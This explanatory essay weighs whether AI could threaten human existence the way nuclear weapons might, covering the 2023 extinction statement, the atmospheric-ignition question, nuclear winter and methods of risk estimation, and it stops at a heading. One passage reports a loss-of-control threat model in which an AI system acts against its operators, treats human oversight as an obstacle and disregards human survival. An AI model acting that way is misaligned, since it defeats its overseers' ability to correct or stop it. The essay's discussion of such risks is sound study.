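# Whether a General-Purpose Computing Technology Could Threaten Human Existence as Nuclear Technology Might

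## The question and the terms it uses

Nuclear weapons and artificial intelligence (AI) often appear together on lists of dangers to humanity as a whole. The pairing looks odd because the two technologies work so differently. A nuclear bomb splits or fuses atomic nuclei and destroys with the energy released, as blast, heat and radiation. A computer turns symbols into other symbols. It uses electricity and gives off some heat, but that heat is not why people consider AI dangerous.

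People who rank the two together reply that energy is the wrong measure. Symbols have effects because something acts on them, such as a bank's payment system, the controls of a power station, a laboratory that makes DNA to order, or a person who follows advice. A program that was good enough at choosing its symbols might therefore have effects far larger than its electricity use would suggest. Sceptics doubt that cleverness would give a program nearly that much influence. Some of the disagreement arises because the two sides use words such as "existential", "general" and "capable" in more than one sense.

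### Existential risk and global catastrophe

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave "existential risk" its usual meaning in *Existential Risks* (2002). He reserved the term for outcomes that would wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. He contrasted these with disasters he called endurable, such as a world war fought with conventional weapons or a Nazi-style Reich that lasted ten years. Both would be horrible, but humanity could eventually recover from either.

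An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. This differs slightly from Bostrom's wording, which refers to intelligent life originating on Earth, and the difference matters for AI. A machine that outlived its makers might count as such life, so a very literal reader of Bostrom could conclude that nothing existential had happened, though most people would disagree.

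In a 2022 law, which the American think tank AEI quotes, the US Congress defined existential risk as only the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves has shown that this definition fails even if extinction is the only concern. Humanity will die out at some point, if only because the universe will run down, and an ending as late as physics allows would not be a catastrophe that anyone could act on. The concern is therefore what Greaves calls early or premature extinction.

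A global catastrophe causes death or destruction worldwide but leaves survivors who could rebuild. Researchers have not agreed on how severe it has to be. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025), a review of the academic literature, gives one proposed threshold of ten million deaths or ten trillion dollars of damage, and another of a tenth of the world's population, or about 800 million people today. The 1918 influenza passes the lower threshold even on the smallest estimate of its toll, 17.4 million deaths, but it killed 1 to 5 per cent of the people then alive, well short of the higher threshold. An existential catastrophe is far worse than either threshold requires. A disaster that killed nine people in ten would leave about 800 million alive, and if they could rebuild, it would still not be existential.

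### General-purpose technologies and general-purpose computers

Economists call a technology general-purpose when people use it across the whole economy, it keeps improving, and it prompts further inventions. Electricity is the standard example. Sam Altman, head of ChatGPT's developer OpenAI, and his colleague Jakub Pachocki compare AI to electricity in *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026). They describe power lines reaching a rural American town in the 1920s, followed by electric pumps, refrigerators and radios. Those later inventions brought most of the benefit, but they took time to arrive and reached people unevenly. This slower process is called diffusion, meaning the spread of a technology into actual use as distinct from its invention.

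Computers have all three marks too. But the phrase "general-purpose computer" refers to something else, and it comes from mathematics.

In 1936 the British mathematician Alan Turing described an imaginary machine that works on a tape of symbols. It reads one symbol, looks up a finite table of rules, writes a symbol, moves one step along the tape and repeats. Each table of rules makes a different machine, so that one adds numbers and another sorts a list. Turing then saw that a table of rules is itself only a string of symbols, and that it can therefore go on a tape like anything else. He showed how to construct a single machine, U, that reads the description of any other machine M, followed by the input x that M would have received, and then does whatever M would have done:

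U(⟨M⟩, x) = M(x)

where ⟨M⟩ stands for the written description of M. Nobody needs to build a new machine for each new job. One machine will do, and the description on the tape is what we now call a program.

Every laptop, phone and server is a practical version of U, Turing's universal machine. It can carry out any computation it has a program for, within the limits of its memory and the time available. In the same work that described U, Turing also proved that there are questions no program can answer in every case.

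AI is software that runs on such machines. Most current systems are neural networks, which are very long lists of numbers and instructions for doing arithmetic with them. Developers start with numbers that give useless results and adjust them in an enormous number of small steps until the results are useful. The chips that do this work multiply and add many numbers quickly, and they could also run a weather forecast.

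Turing's result implies that an inspector cannot declare a computer harmless by examining its hardware, because the computer's behaviour depends on its program. But the result gives no reason to think that a dangerous program exists, and a universal machine could run one only if someone already had it.

### Capability, generality and power

Capability is how well a system performs a task, compared with people or with other systems. Generality is how many different kinds of task one system can perform. A system can have a lot of one and little of the other. The chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, but could do little besides play chess. The first version of ChatGPT, released in 2022, could write poems, letters and short programs, but none as well as a good professional.

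The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an evidence survey that more than a hundred experts helped to guide, defines general-purpose AI as models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks in different contexts. It also calls their capabilities "jagged". In early 2026, the leading systems could answer expert-level questions in mathematics and science but had trouble counting the objects in a picture. A single number therefore cannot measure how capable a general system is, although people on both sides of the argument often talk as if it could.

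By late 2026, AI systems work as agents, carrying out multi-step tasks without a person directing each step. In mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour, according to Fortune (2026). The figure does not measure what the agents achieved. By its own measures, OpenAI also has an "automated research intern", a system that completes well-defined research tasks under human direction, and it aims to have a more independent automated researcher by March 2028. OpenAI stated in September that AI driving the creation of its own successors with no human help "is not happening today", as quoted in The Star's *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026).

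A superintelligence is a hypothetical system that would outperform humans at nearly every cognitive task. It would be more capable than artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly defined as a system that matches people across most intellectual work. In OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Altman and his colleagues Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that within ten years AI systems could conceivably exceed expert skill in most domains and do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations.

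The three men also wrote that superintelligence would be more powerful than any technology humanity had faced before. This is a further claim, because power is the ability to change one's surroundings, and it depends on tools, resources and permission as well as on intelligence. A brilliant prisoner has very little power, and a number of dictators have had great power without much intelligence. Anyone who argues from "it would be cleverer than us" to "it could do what it liked with us" still has to explain how it would get that power.

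### Who made the comparison

The best-known version of this comparison is a one-sentence statement published on 30 May 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation in San Francisco (Center for AI Safety, *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, 2023; DW, *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'*, 2023). It said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority alongside other societal-scale ...". Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists alive, signed it. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, three of the leading AI companies, also signed, but the leaders of Meta did not. Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, said he wanted people to have the kind of conversations that nuclear scientists were having before anyone built the atomic bomb.

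The sentence places the two dangers on one list of priorities without equating their size. It gives no probability of extinction and no account of how it would come about. The headline of the Center's own press release went further, describing the risk from AI as "on Scale with Nuclear War". Within weeks, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told reporters that scientists had declared AI an existential threat "on a par with the risk of nuclear war", according to ThePrint. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, cite a still stronger claim by the entrepreneur Elon Musk, that AI is a "significantly higher risk" than nuclear weapons, though they themselves find more differences than similarities between the two.

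The signatures are good evidence that the worry is not a fringe one, but much weaker evidence that it is correct, because a signature comes without an argument. The physicist Michael Nielsen, who takes the danger seriously, judges in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* (2023) that the current arguments on both sides "aren't very good", which he attributes to the difficulty of the problem. He also judges that many people pick a side based on tribe and self-interest.

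A second form of the comparison concerns institutions. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, polices civilian nuclear energy. Eight days before the Center's statement, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever had proposed "something like an IAEA" for superintelligence, an international authority with power to inspect systems, require audits and restrict deployment. Guterres said in June 2023 that he would favour an AI agency inspired by the IAEA. Japan Today's *OpenAI's Altman says world 'urgently' needs AI regulation* (2026) reports that Altman returned to the idea at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026. In July he proposed a forum led by the United States, and according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026), he named aviation safety rules and international financial standards as models alongside the IAEA.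 Aviation has safety rules even though a plane crash could not end humanity, so a call for AI inspectors does not commit anyone to the view that AI is as destructive as a nuclear bomb.

Governments have not yet created such an agency. In September 2026 President Donald Trump told the United Nations that his country "rejects" a global attempt to regulate AI. A day later Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, warned the Security Council that badly managed AI could be "a risk to humanity as a whole". ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026) covers both speeches. Guterres was still calling on states "to begin discussions" on a common framework at a summit in Barbados that November, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* (2026).

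### Three claims that people run together

Anyone who likens AI to nuclear weapons as a threat to human existence may have any of these in mind:

- Nuclear technology could end humanity.
- Computing as such could end humanity.
- A sufficiently capable and general computer system could end humanity.

Each can be true or false whatever the truth about the others.

Many writers treat it as settled that nuclear technology could end human existence. Klyman and Piliero, for example, mention in passing that the world invented "the ability to destroy all of humanity". ÓhÉigeartaigh disagrees. He judges that a nuclear war would be unlikely to cause extinction directly, though it would badly damage humanity's ability to cope with other threats. If he is right, nuclear war, the usual benchmark for an existential danger, may be a global catastrophe instead. AI would be no safer as a result, but "as dangerous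 as nuclear war" would be a weaker claim than it sounds, and a danger of outright extinction would have to be worse than nuclear war.

Hardly anyone argues that computing as such threatens human existence. In 2023 Altman, Brockman and Sutskever said the risks of AI systems at the time were comparable to those of other internet technologies, and they wanted companies to remain free to develop models below a significant capability threshold without licences or audits. Pointing out that a computer only moves symbols around is a fair answer to someone who fears computers in general. It does not address the worry about very capable systems, which concerns what a particular program might do through the people and machines that act on its output.

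That leaves the capable and general system, which the signatories of 2023 had in mind. ÓhÉigeartaigh identifies three proposed routes from AI to global catastrophe. People might use AI to fight more destructive wars. AI might speed up other dangerous sciences, such as biology, faster than governments can respond. The third route is loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they can no longer stop or correct it. He considers loss of control of an AGI the route most directly tied to extinction, because such a system could treat human oversight as an obstacle and remake the environment without regard for human survival. He adds that many research leaders think such outcomes highly unlikely.

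A computing technology could threaten human existence by advancing other sciences, even if no machine rebelled. Nielsen argues that deep understanding is always dual use, meaning that it serves both harmful and helpful ends. Relativity and quantum mechanics, for example, contributed to modern medicine and computing, and also to nuclear weapons. On his account, a system that greatly increased human understanding would produce both kinds of result. He asks whether there is some easy recipe for ending humanity that people have so far been too stupid to find. No one knows whether such a recipe exists, and if none does, a system built to search for one would find nothing, however capable it was. Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis grows out of a similar concern. It holds that continued invention will at some point make civilisation's devastation extremely likely unless policing and global governance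 become far stronger.

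## Whether nuclear technology could end the world

The belief that nuclear technology could end humanity rests on two fears. In 1942, some of the physicists planning the atomic bomb worried that a single explosion might ignite the whole atmosphere. Forty years later, atmospheric scientists began to warn that smoke from burning cities could darken the sky and ruin harvests around the world. Both fears stem from the energy that an atomic nucleus can release, but they otherwise have little in common.

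### How fission differs from earlier explosives

A chemical explosive releases energy by rearranging atoms, which moves the electrons that bind them but leaves their nuclei unchanged. A molecule of TNT, for example, releases about ten electronvolts, a unit physicists use for energy at this scale. Fission splits the nucleus itself, and each uranium nucleus that splits releases about 200 million electronvolts. Since a uranium atom weighs roughly as much as a molecule of TNT, fission releases about twenty million times as much energy per kilogram.

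Fission can release useful amounts of energy because one fission can trigger others. A neutron can split a nucleus of uranium-235, which releases two or three more neutrons. Let k be the average number of these that go on to split another nucleus. One fission then leads to kⁿ fissions after n generations. The reaction dies out if k is below 1, runs steadily if k is exactly 1, as in a power reactor, and grows exponentially if k is above 1. Bomb designers raise k above 1 by packing enough material closely enough together that few neutrons escape.

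Suppose that k is 2, so that the number of fissions doubles each time. After 80 doublings it has reached

2⁸⁰ ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁴

There are 6 × 10²³ atoms in 235 grams of uranium-235, so the atoms split in the last generation weigh about half a kilogram. Each generation lasts around ten billionths of a second, and all 80 take less than a microsecond. Splitting half a kilogram of uranium releases as much energy as about 9,000 tons of TNT, and the earlier generations together add about as much again. The total is close to the yield of the first atomic explosion, the Trinity test in New Mexico in July 1945. About 99.9 per cent of the energy comes from the last ten doublings, so a core that flies apart a tenth of a microsecond too early produces very little.

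Even a perfectly efficient bomb stops reacting once it has used up its uranium or plutonium. In 1942, scientists worried that material outside the bomb might also act as fuel.

### Whether a bomb could ignite the air

In July 1942 the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon direct the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, met a small group of theorists in Berkeley. *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (2023) lists Edward Teller, Hans Bethe and Emil Konopinski among those present. Teller hoped that a fission bomb could heat deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, until its nuclei fused and released still more energy.

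Nuclei carry positive charge and repel one another, so they fuse only if they collide very fast, which in a gas requires a very high temperature. Teller wondered whether a bomb that could fuse deuterium might also fuse the nitrogen that makes up nearly four-fifths of the air. The heat from fusing nitrogen nuclei might cause more to fuse in the air nearby, and the reaction might spread around the planet.

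Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* prints a 1991 interview in which Bethe described what followed. Oppenheimer called it "a terrible possibility" and went to Michigan to tell his superior, Arthur Compton. Bethe worked out whether two nitrogen nuclei could get close enough to react, and found it "just incredibly unlikely". In an earlier interview, quoted in Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, he said he had not believed it "from the first minute". He had also found unjustified assumptions in Teller's calculation.

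Bethe (1946) explained his reasons to the public in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. A bomb contains a great deal of inert material, such as the firing mechanism, which limits how hot the surroundings can get. He estimated that the air or water around a bomb would reach about a million degrees. The centre of an ordinary star is about 20 million degrees, and even there the main reactions take millions of years to use up their fuel. He estimated that reactions this slow are at least 10¹⁴ times too slow to cause an explosion. A star can keep burning at this pace because its radiation takes so long to escape, but a small pocket of hot air or water loses its heat almost at once.

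Konopinski, Teller and their colleague Cloyd Marvin set out a fuller calculation in August 1946, in a secret Los Alamos report numbered LA-602. They wanted to know whether hot air could gain energy from fusion faster than it lost energy by radiation, and they expressed the answer as a "safety factor":

safety factor = rate of energy loss ÷ rate of energy production

If the factor is above 1, the air cools and the reaction stops, but if it is below 1, the air keeps heating itself and the reaction can spread.

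When the three physicists were unsure of a value, they chose a dangerous one. They assumed that nitrogen nuclei reacted whenever they collided with enough energy to overcome their repulsion, and that every reaction released 17.7 million electronvolts, the most that any of the likely reactions could give. They then traced how that energy would escape. Wiescher and Langanke (2024) explain in *Manhattan Project astrophysics* that fast nuclei share their energy more readily with other nuclei than with electrons. The electrons give off the energy as X-rays when they swerve past nuclei, and it escapes because air is transparent to those X-rays.

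On these assumptions the losses always exceeded the gains, but the margin shrank as the temperature rose. At its lowest, the safety factor was about 1.6. The abstract, reprinted in Today I Found Out's *Is It Really Possible for a Nuke to Ignite the Atmosphere?*, places this low point at a temperature just above 10 million electronvolts.

The margin of safety at Trinity was much larger than 1.6. A temperature of 10 million electronvolts is more than a hundred billion degrees, about a hundred thousand times hotter than Bethe's estimate for the air around a bomb. A bomb would also have to heat a large region to that temperature, because the particles released by fusion travel a long way before they give up their energy. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller considered a sphere with a radius of 57 metres. Heating that much air to that temperature would take more than 20,000 megatons, or about a million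 Trinity explosions, even if no energy were wasted. They estimated that the bomb would have to be larger than 1,000 cubic metres.

They added that a large enough region of hot air would have a further protection, because the escaping radiation would collide with hot electrons and carry off some of their energy. Physicists call such collisions Compton scattering, after the same Arthur Compton. The abstract's last sentence concludes that this effect would make a chain reaction in air impossible even with much bigger bombs, although Wiescher and Langanke read the abstract as leaving that danger open.

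The conclusion of LA-602 is less firm than its abstract. The three physicists thought it "unreasonable to expect" that the nitrogen reaction could spread, and unlimited spread even less likely. But they could not exclude "some other less simple mode of burning". They asked for more work because the argument was complex and lacked satisfactory experimental support. They also warned that a reaction which died out within a few hundred metres might still contaminate the atmosphere enough to cause a worldwide catastrophe.

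In the early 1950s, Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to measure how readily nuclei such as nitrogen and oxygen fuse. Alexander Zucker, one of the young scientists who made the measurements, recalled that nobody told them directly what the measurements were for. According to Wiescher and Langanke, the results showed that nitrogen fuses less readily than LA-602 had assumed. They add that a bomb heats the air to only a few million degrees, far too little for nitrogen nuclei to overcome their repulsion at any significant rate. In 1961 the Soviet Union exploded a 50-megaton bomb, the largest ever, without igniting the atmosphere.

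In 1979, Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, two physicists at the Livermore weapons laboratory, asked what it would take for a nuclear detonation to spread through a planet's air or oceans. They found that neither the Earth's air nor its oceans could sustain such a detonation under any circumstances. An ocean with about twenty times as much deuterium could, but only if a bomb of 20 million megatons set it off.

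### The three-in-a-million story

A popular anecdote about the probability comes from the novelist Pearl S. Buck, who in 1959 published an account of a conversation with Compton. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes it. In her telling, Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporising the Earth had been above "approximately three in one million", and the calculated chance was slightly lower. Horgan gives her figure as one in three million, which is nine times smaller.

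The radiation physicist Horace Dudley revived the story in 1975, and Bethe replied that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton. Ignition, Bethe wrote, "is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible". Buck's figure deserves very little weight, because he published it seventeen years after the Berkeley meeting and LA-602 compares rates of energy but gives no probability of disaster. According to Bethe, Compton had never seen the calculations that settled the question, which might explain why it continued to trouble him.

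It is less clear how certain anyone could have been at the time of the Trinity test, a year before LA-602. Bethe told Horgan that he was completely certain the bomb would not ignite the atmosphere and that his only worry was a dud. Wiescher and Langanke point out that nobody had yet measured how readily the relevant nuclei fused, so physicists could not strictly rule out ignition. Teller wrote to the physicist Enrico Fermi in October 1945 that the risk had been greater at Trinity than it would be with a hydrogen bomb, because the earlier conclusions rested on longer extrapolations from known facts.

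Bethe has the stronger argument. A missing measurement matters much less if even its worst plausible value would not change the answer. Bethe wrote in 1946 that he had allowed for a resonance (an energy at which nuclei react unusually readily) of the greatest possible strength, and the result was still many powers of ten short of a chain reaction. But assuming the worst value protects only against errors in quantities that someone thought to include.

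### Castle Bravo

In 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. According to *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026), the designers expected a yield of about 6 megatons and got 15. The excess alone was about 600 times the size of the Hiroshima explosion. Fallout exposed more than a thousand people to serious levels of radiation and killed some of them, though the number of deaths is disputed.

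Bravo's designers wrongly expected the lithium-7 in its fuel to stay inert. The fuel also contained lithium-6, a slightly lighter form, which neutrons inside the bomb turn into tritium. Tritium is the heaviest form of hydrogen, and it fuses with deuterium far more easily than deuterium fuses with itself. The lithium-7 turned into tritium as well, and this extra tritium supplied the extra yield.

These were outstanding scientists working on a central problem in their own field. Nielsen is glad that they got the lithium-7 reaction wrong and the nitrogen reaction right, rather than the reverse. The difference was partly luck, but the two calculations also had different aims. Bravo's designers wanted to predict a yield, and they treated a reaction as negligible because they believed it was. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller wanted to rule out a disaster, so they counted the nitrogen reaction at full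 strength, though they had no evidence that it was nearly that strong.

Bravo's yield was two and a half times the prediction. An error that large in the wrong direction would eliminate a safety factor of 1.6, but it would make no difference at the temperatures real bombs produce in air, where the margin is many powers of ten. However, no such margin accounts for the chance that the safety calculation itself is wrong.

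### Nuclear winter, link by link

At the end of his 1946 article, Bethe wrote that some scientists might see a remote chance that the physics was mistaken, but that all would agree atomic war was an immeasurably greater danger. He wrote this decades before anyone modelled what such a war might do to the climate.

*How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025) describes how scientists, including the astronomer Carl Sagan, began using early climate models in the early 1980s to study a general war between the United States and the Soviet Union. They predicted twilight at noon and freezing temperatures in summer, and called the result "nuclear winter". Larger studies later in the decade moderated the most extreme predictions but upheld the general picture.

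The most thorough recent review of the evidence is the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (June 2025), which a committee of American scientists wrote at the request of Congress. The committee followed the argument from the choice of targets to the effect on food supplies, with each step depending on the one before it.

A nuclear explosion gives off a pulse of heat that can ignite materials kilometres away. The blast wave that follows can blow out flames, but it also breaks buildings open and starts new fires in the rubble. If enough fuel is burning over a wide enough area, separate fires can merge into a firestorm, with a strong column of hot air rising from its centre. How a modern city would burn is uncertain, because building materials and safety standards have changed since the great urban fires of the past. Nobody knows how well rubble burns compared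 with standing buildings, or how much firefighters could do without working water mains.

Black carbon soot matters most because it absorbs sunlight. How much a fire produces depends on what burns and how, and is uncertain even for ordinary buildings. Fires in poorly ventilated rooms produce more soot, a complication discussed in an August episode of Fire Science Show (2026), a podcast for fire engineers.

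The height soot reaches matters as much as the amount. In the lower atmosphere, rain and settling remove smoke within days or weeks. Smoke can stay for years in the stratosphere, which begins around 10 to 15 kilometres up, because the air there grows warmer with height and this limits vertical mixing. Soot can also rise further after it enters the atmosphere, because it absorbs sunlight and warms the air around it. Two fires that burn the same amount of fuel may therefore have very different effects on the world's climate if one sends its smoke to 8 kilometres and the other to 18.

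A simple product shows why estimates vary so much. The mass of soot in the stratosphere is roughly

M = n × A × F × b × s × h

where n is the number of explosions that start large fires, A the area that each one burns, F the fuel per square metre, b the fraction of it that burns, s the soot from each kilogram burned, and h the share of that soot which reaches the stratosphere. Suppose that researchers knew n exactly but could be wrong by a factor of two, either way, about each of the other five. If all five errors went the same way, M would be 32 times too large or 32 times too small. In practice the errors would partly cancel, but researchers do not know n either, because it depends on decisions that commanders would take during a war.

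Soot in the stratosphere would dim sunlight at ground level almost immediately. Land would cool quickly and the oceans slowly, and rainfall would change within about two weeks. Damage to the ozone layer would let through more ultraviolet light, while the light that plants use would weaken. These effects would not be proportional to the amount of soot. Small amounts would lower temperatures by less than a tenth of a degree, and above a certain thickness, more soot would make little further difference.

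Crops would face a shorter growing season with less light and rain, and the committee expects the largest effects in temperate farmland north of about 30 degrees latitude. Some dry regions might become more productive, since cooler soil loses less water. Most research on crops and climate concerns gradual warming, and scientists cannot simply reverse its findings to predict the effects of sudden cooling. How people fared would depend on food stocks, trade, and whether countries shared or hoarded food.

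### What the National Academies concluded, and where scientists divide

The National Academies committee judged that scientists understand the climate system relatively well. They know much less about how targets would be chosen, how fires would behave, and how ecosystems and human societies would respond. The committee saw a paradox in the fact that policymakers most need answers on the subjects where uncertainty is greatest. Because uncertainty builds up at each step from targeting to the effects on society, the committee concluded that nobody can yet put precise numbers on the consequences of a given war.

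The committee also thought that many earlier studies had assumed wars that were too large. Some assumed that tens of thousands of high-yield warheads would explode, far more than today's stockpiles would allow, and some assumed that countries would fire their entire arsenals. The committee found it more plausible that a country would use about half of its arsenal and keep the rest in reserve. Its own scenarios involve one, 150, 400 and 2,000 warheads. It expects military planners to aim mainly at targets outside cities, where there is usually less to burn.

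These corrections suggest less soot than the older studies did, but they do not rule out nuclear winter. The committee ran no climate models of its own and did not connect its scenarios to particular outcomes, so its review does not establish whether a nuclear war would cause a global famine. Its remit also excluded radioactive fallout.

According to Ross, scientists largely agree that the world would cool substantially if city fires put large amounts of smoke into the upper atmosphere. They disagree about whether the smoke would get there. Researchers at universities and civilian government laboratories have generally found that it could. In 2007 a group of them calculated that a war between the United States and Russia, even with their reduced arsenals, could cool the planet as much as the coldest part of the last ice age. Researchers at Los Alamos and Livermore, which design American nuclear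 weapons, have generally found the danger to be smaller.

Teller was sceptical of nuclear winter, and in the 1980s he accused Sagan of propaganda. He did not directly deny that a nuclear war might cool the climate, but argued that too much was uncertain for anyone to know.

Ross, a historian, attributes the division largely to institutional interests. If a successful first strike would freeze the attacker's own crops, the threat of one becomes less credible, and the weapons laboratories benefit from a strategy that maintains the threat. He observes that the laboratories have resumed this research without collaborating with the civilian scientists who have worked on it for years. That is a fair criticism of how the laboratories work, but it does not show how high smoke from a burning city would rise, and Ross acknowledges that the university scientists of the 1980s were not politically neutral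 either. The groups could resolve more of their disagreement by testing their fire models against the same data, and the committee recommended organised comparisons of this kind. A United Nations scientific panel is due to publish its own assessment in 2027.

### From famine to extinction

If the more pessimistic scientists are right, a large nuclear war would cause years of failed harvests, and deaths could far exceed any threshold for a global catastrophe. Extinction would take much more, because every group of survivors would have to die out. Nielsen notes that there are still enough warheads to destroy every city with more than 100,000 people. That would be the worst event in human history, but it would leave alive a great many people who live elsewhere.

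Some people might survive a nuclear war, partly because all the explosions in the National Academies' scenarios take place in the Northern Hemisphere and partly because the smoke would clear within years. However, the committee expects regional differences to shrink as a war grows larger, so distance might offer less protection in the worst cases. The cooling could last for decades after the smoke cleared, and the spread of snow and ice, which reflect sunlight, might prolong it further. A society that survived the famine might also fail to rebuild, which would still count as an existential catastrophe.

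Nuclear weapons could also be designed to contaminate. In 1950 the physicist Leo Szilard proposed hydrogen bombs containing cobalt and projected that a small number of them could make the whole world uninhabitable. As far as anyone knows, no country has built one. Nielsen doubts that they would be as destructive as Szilard expected, although he thinks that by 1960 the great powers could plausibly threaten humanity's existence. ÓhÉigeartaigh considers direct extinction from nuclear war unlikely.

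Physicists could rule out a nuclear explosion igniting the atmosphere because the answer depended on a few quantities they could calculate and later measure, and even the worst plausible values gave the same result. They cannot settle the danger of nuclear winter this way because its severity depends on which targets commanders choose, how modern cities burn and how governments respond to food shortages. Plausible assumptions about these give anything from slight cooling to global famine. Researchers still disagree about whether even the worst outcome would end humanity.

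## How technology risks are usually judged and when the method fails

Engineers usually test a new technology, release it, find out how it fails and then correct it. This has worked very well for most purposes, and commercial aviation is one of the best examples. The atomic bomb was an unusual case, because the physicists who planned it wanted to know, before anyone exploded one, whether it could ignite the air.

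### Probability times harm

Safety engineers often compare dangers by their expected loss:

expected loss = probability of the accident × harm it would do

Suppose a faulty part causes one crash in every 10 million flights, airlines make 2 million flights a year with it, and each crash kills 150 people. The fault would cause a crash every five years on average, so the expected loss is 30 deaths a year. A regulator can compare this figure with the cost of replacing the part, or with the expected losses from other faults, and deal with the worst problem first.

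If accidents are common enough to count, the probability can come from accident records. For rarer disasters, engineers draw a fault tree. They begin with the disaster, such as a total loss of control over the aircraft, and work backwards to the combinations of smaller failures that could produce it. Imagine an aircraft with three hydraulic systems, any one of which can move its control surfaces, and suppose that each fails once in 10,000 flight hours. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing all three in the same hour is

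10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻¹²

or one in a trillion. Engineers know from long experience how often pumps and valves fail, so they can estimate the probability of a disaster that has never happened.

However, the failures may not be independent. In July 1989 the tail engine of a United Airlines DC-10 burst over Iowa, and the fragments disabled all three hydraulic systems at once. The pilots steered by varying the thrust of the two remaining engines and crash-landed at Sioux City, where 112 of the 296 people on board died. The manufacturer then added a valve to keep some hydraulic fluid in the aircraft after similar damage.

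Aviation has improved through many episodes like this one. Investigators find the cause of a crash, and regulators write a standard based on the findings. Bereaved families can sue, and insurers charge more for a poor safety record, so airlines and manufacturers have a financial reason to prevent accidents even before regulators require it.

### What trial and error requires

The Sioux City crash killed a limited number of people, and everyone who needed to learn from it was still alive. Investigators knew about it within minutes and could compare it with many earlier crashes. Trial and error works only when the harm is limited and survivable, accidents recur often enough to reveal a pattern, and people notice the harm in time to act.

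People often notice a technology's harms too late. Nielsen's examples are asbestos, the pesticide DDT, leaded petrol and CFCs, the refrigerant gases that damaged the ozone layer. Their inventors meant to help, and critics made little progress because the benefits looked large and the harms were easy to dispute. Diseases caused by asbestos often appear decades after exposure, so builders could keep installing it long after it had begun to kill people. Nielsen says these mistakes made millions suffer, but humanity survived and could still correct them.

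Liability and insurance also depend on harm being limited. A company cannot pay out more than it owns, and extinction would leave no claimants or courts. The economist Robin Hanson still recommends both tools for AI. In *AI Is GPT, & GPTs Go Slow* (GPT here means general-purpose technology), he proposes insurance against mass job losses. He considers damage from self-improving AI agents a small risk, and would address it by adding extra legal liability for incidents that come closer to that case. This is sensible because victims can still sue after a minor incident, but it helps only if minor incidents come before the major one.

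### How much a clean record proves

People often defend a technology by pointing out that nothing terrible has happened yet. How much reassurance this gives depends on the number of trials. If every trial has the same independent chance p of disaster, the probability of getting through n trials without one is

(1 − p)ⁿ

By convention, statisticians rule out a value of p that would make the observed record less than 5 per cent likely. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and solving for small p gives

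p ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. A thousand trials without a disaster therefore leave open any rate up to about 3 in 1,000. The true rate may be far lower, or zero, but the record alone cannot establish that.

American and European regulators expect any failure that would destroy an airliner to happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. Demonstrating this from flying alone would take 3 billion hours without such a failure, or a thousand years for a thousand aircraft each flying 3,000 hours a year. Regulators cannot wait that long, so they rely on fault trees.

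NASA's space shuttle had a much shorter record. It had flown 24 times without losing a crew when *Challenger* broke up in January 1986, killing all seven people on board. For 24 safe flights, the 3/n rule gives an upper limit on the risk of 3/24, or one disaster in eight flights. According to the physicist Richard Feynman, who helped investigate the accident, NASA's managers had put the risk at about one in 100,000. They would have needed 300,000 safe flights to support that figure from the flight record alone. Two of the programme's 135 flights ended in disaster.

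Before the 1986 Challenger disaster, engineers including Roger Boisjoly warned against launching in cold weather, which could stiffen the rubber seals in the booster rockets. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) likens warnings about AI to theirs, and considers the objection that the engineers had objective probabilities while nobody has any for AI. It replies that the difference is one of degree. The engineers had no large statistical trials either, and risk managers often have to work with imprecise and disputed expert judgements, because doing nothing is also a choice. That is fair, but the difference is large, because the engineers had seen damage to the same seals on earlier flights, which is much more specific evidence than anyone has about a superintelligence.

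Nuclear weapons have a longer record. Nielsen points out that 81 years have passed since Hiroshima and Nagasaki without anyone using them in war again. If each year counts as one trial, the rule leaves open a risk of up to 3.7 per cent a year. Even at a risk of 1 per cent a year, there would be a 44 per cent chance of getting through 81 years without another use. Arsenals and governments change, so the years are not identical trials. Near misses provide more information. Nielsen says that two Soviet officers, Stanislav Petrov and Vasili Arkhipov, each prevented a full-scale nuclear exchange on separate occasions. But estimating a yearly risk from such incidents requires judging how close each came to war.

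Even a risk too small to notice in one lifetime adds up. If the chance of an existential catastrophe is p each year, the chance of at least one in t years is

1 − (1 − p)ᵗ

If the annual probability p of a catastrophe is 0.1 per cent, the chance of one occurring is 9.5 per cent over a century and 63 per cent over 1,000 years. A person who lived for 80 years would have a 92 per cent chance of never seeing one. By the 3/n rule, a civilisation would need 3,000 years without a catastrophe to rule out a risk that high from experience alone. If the risk really were that high, the civilisation would have only a 5 per cent chance of lasting that long.

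### Whether survivors can trust their own past

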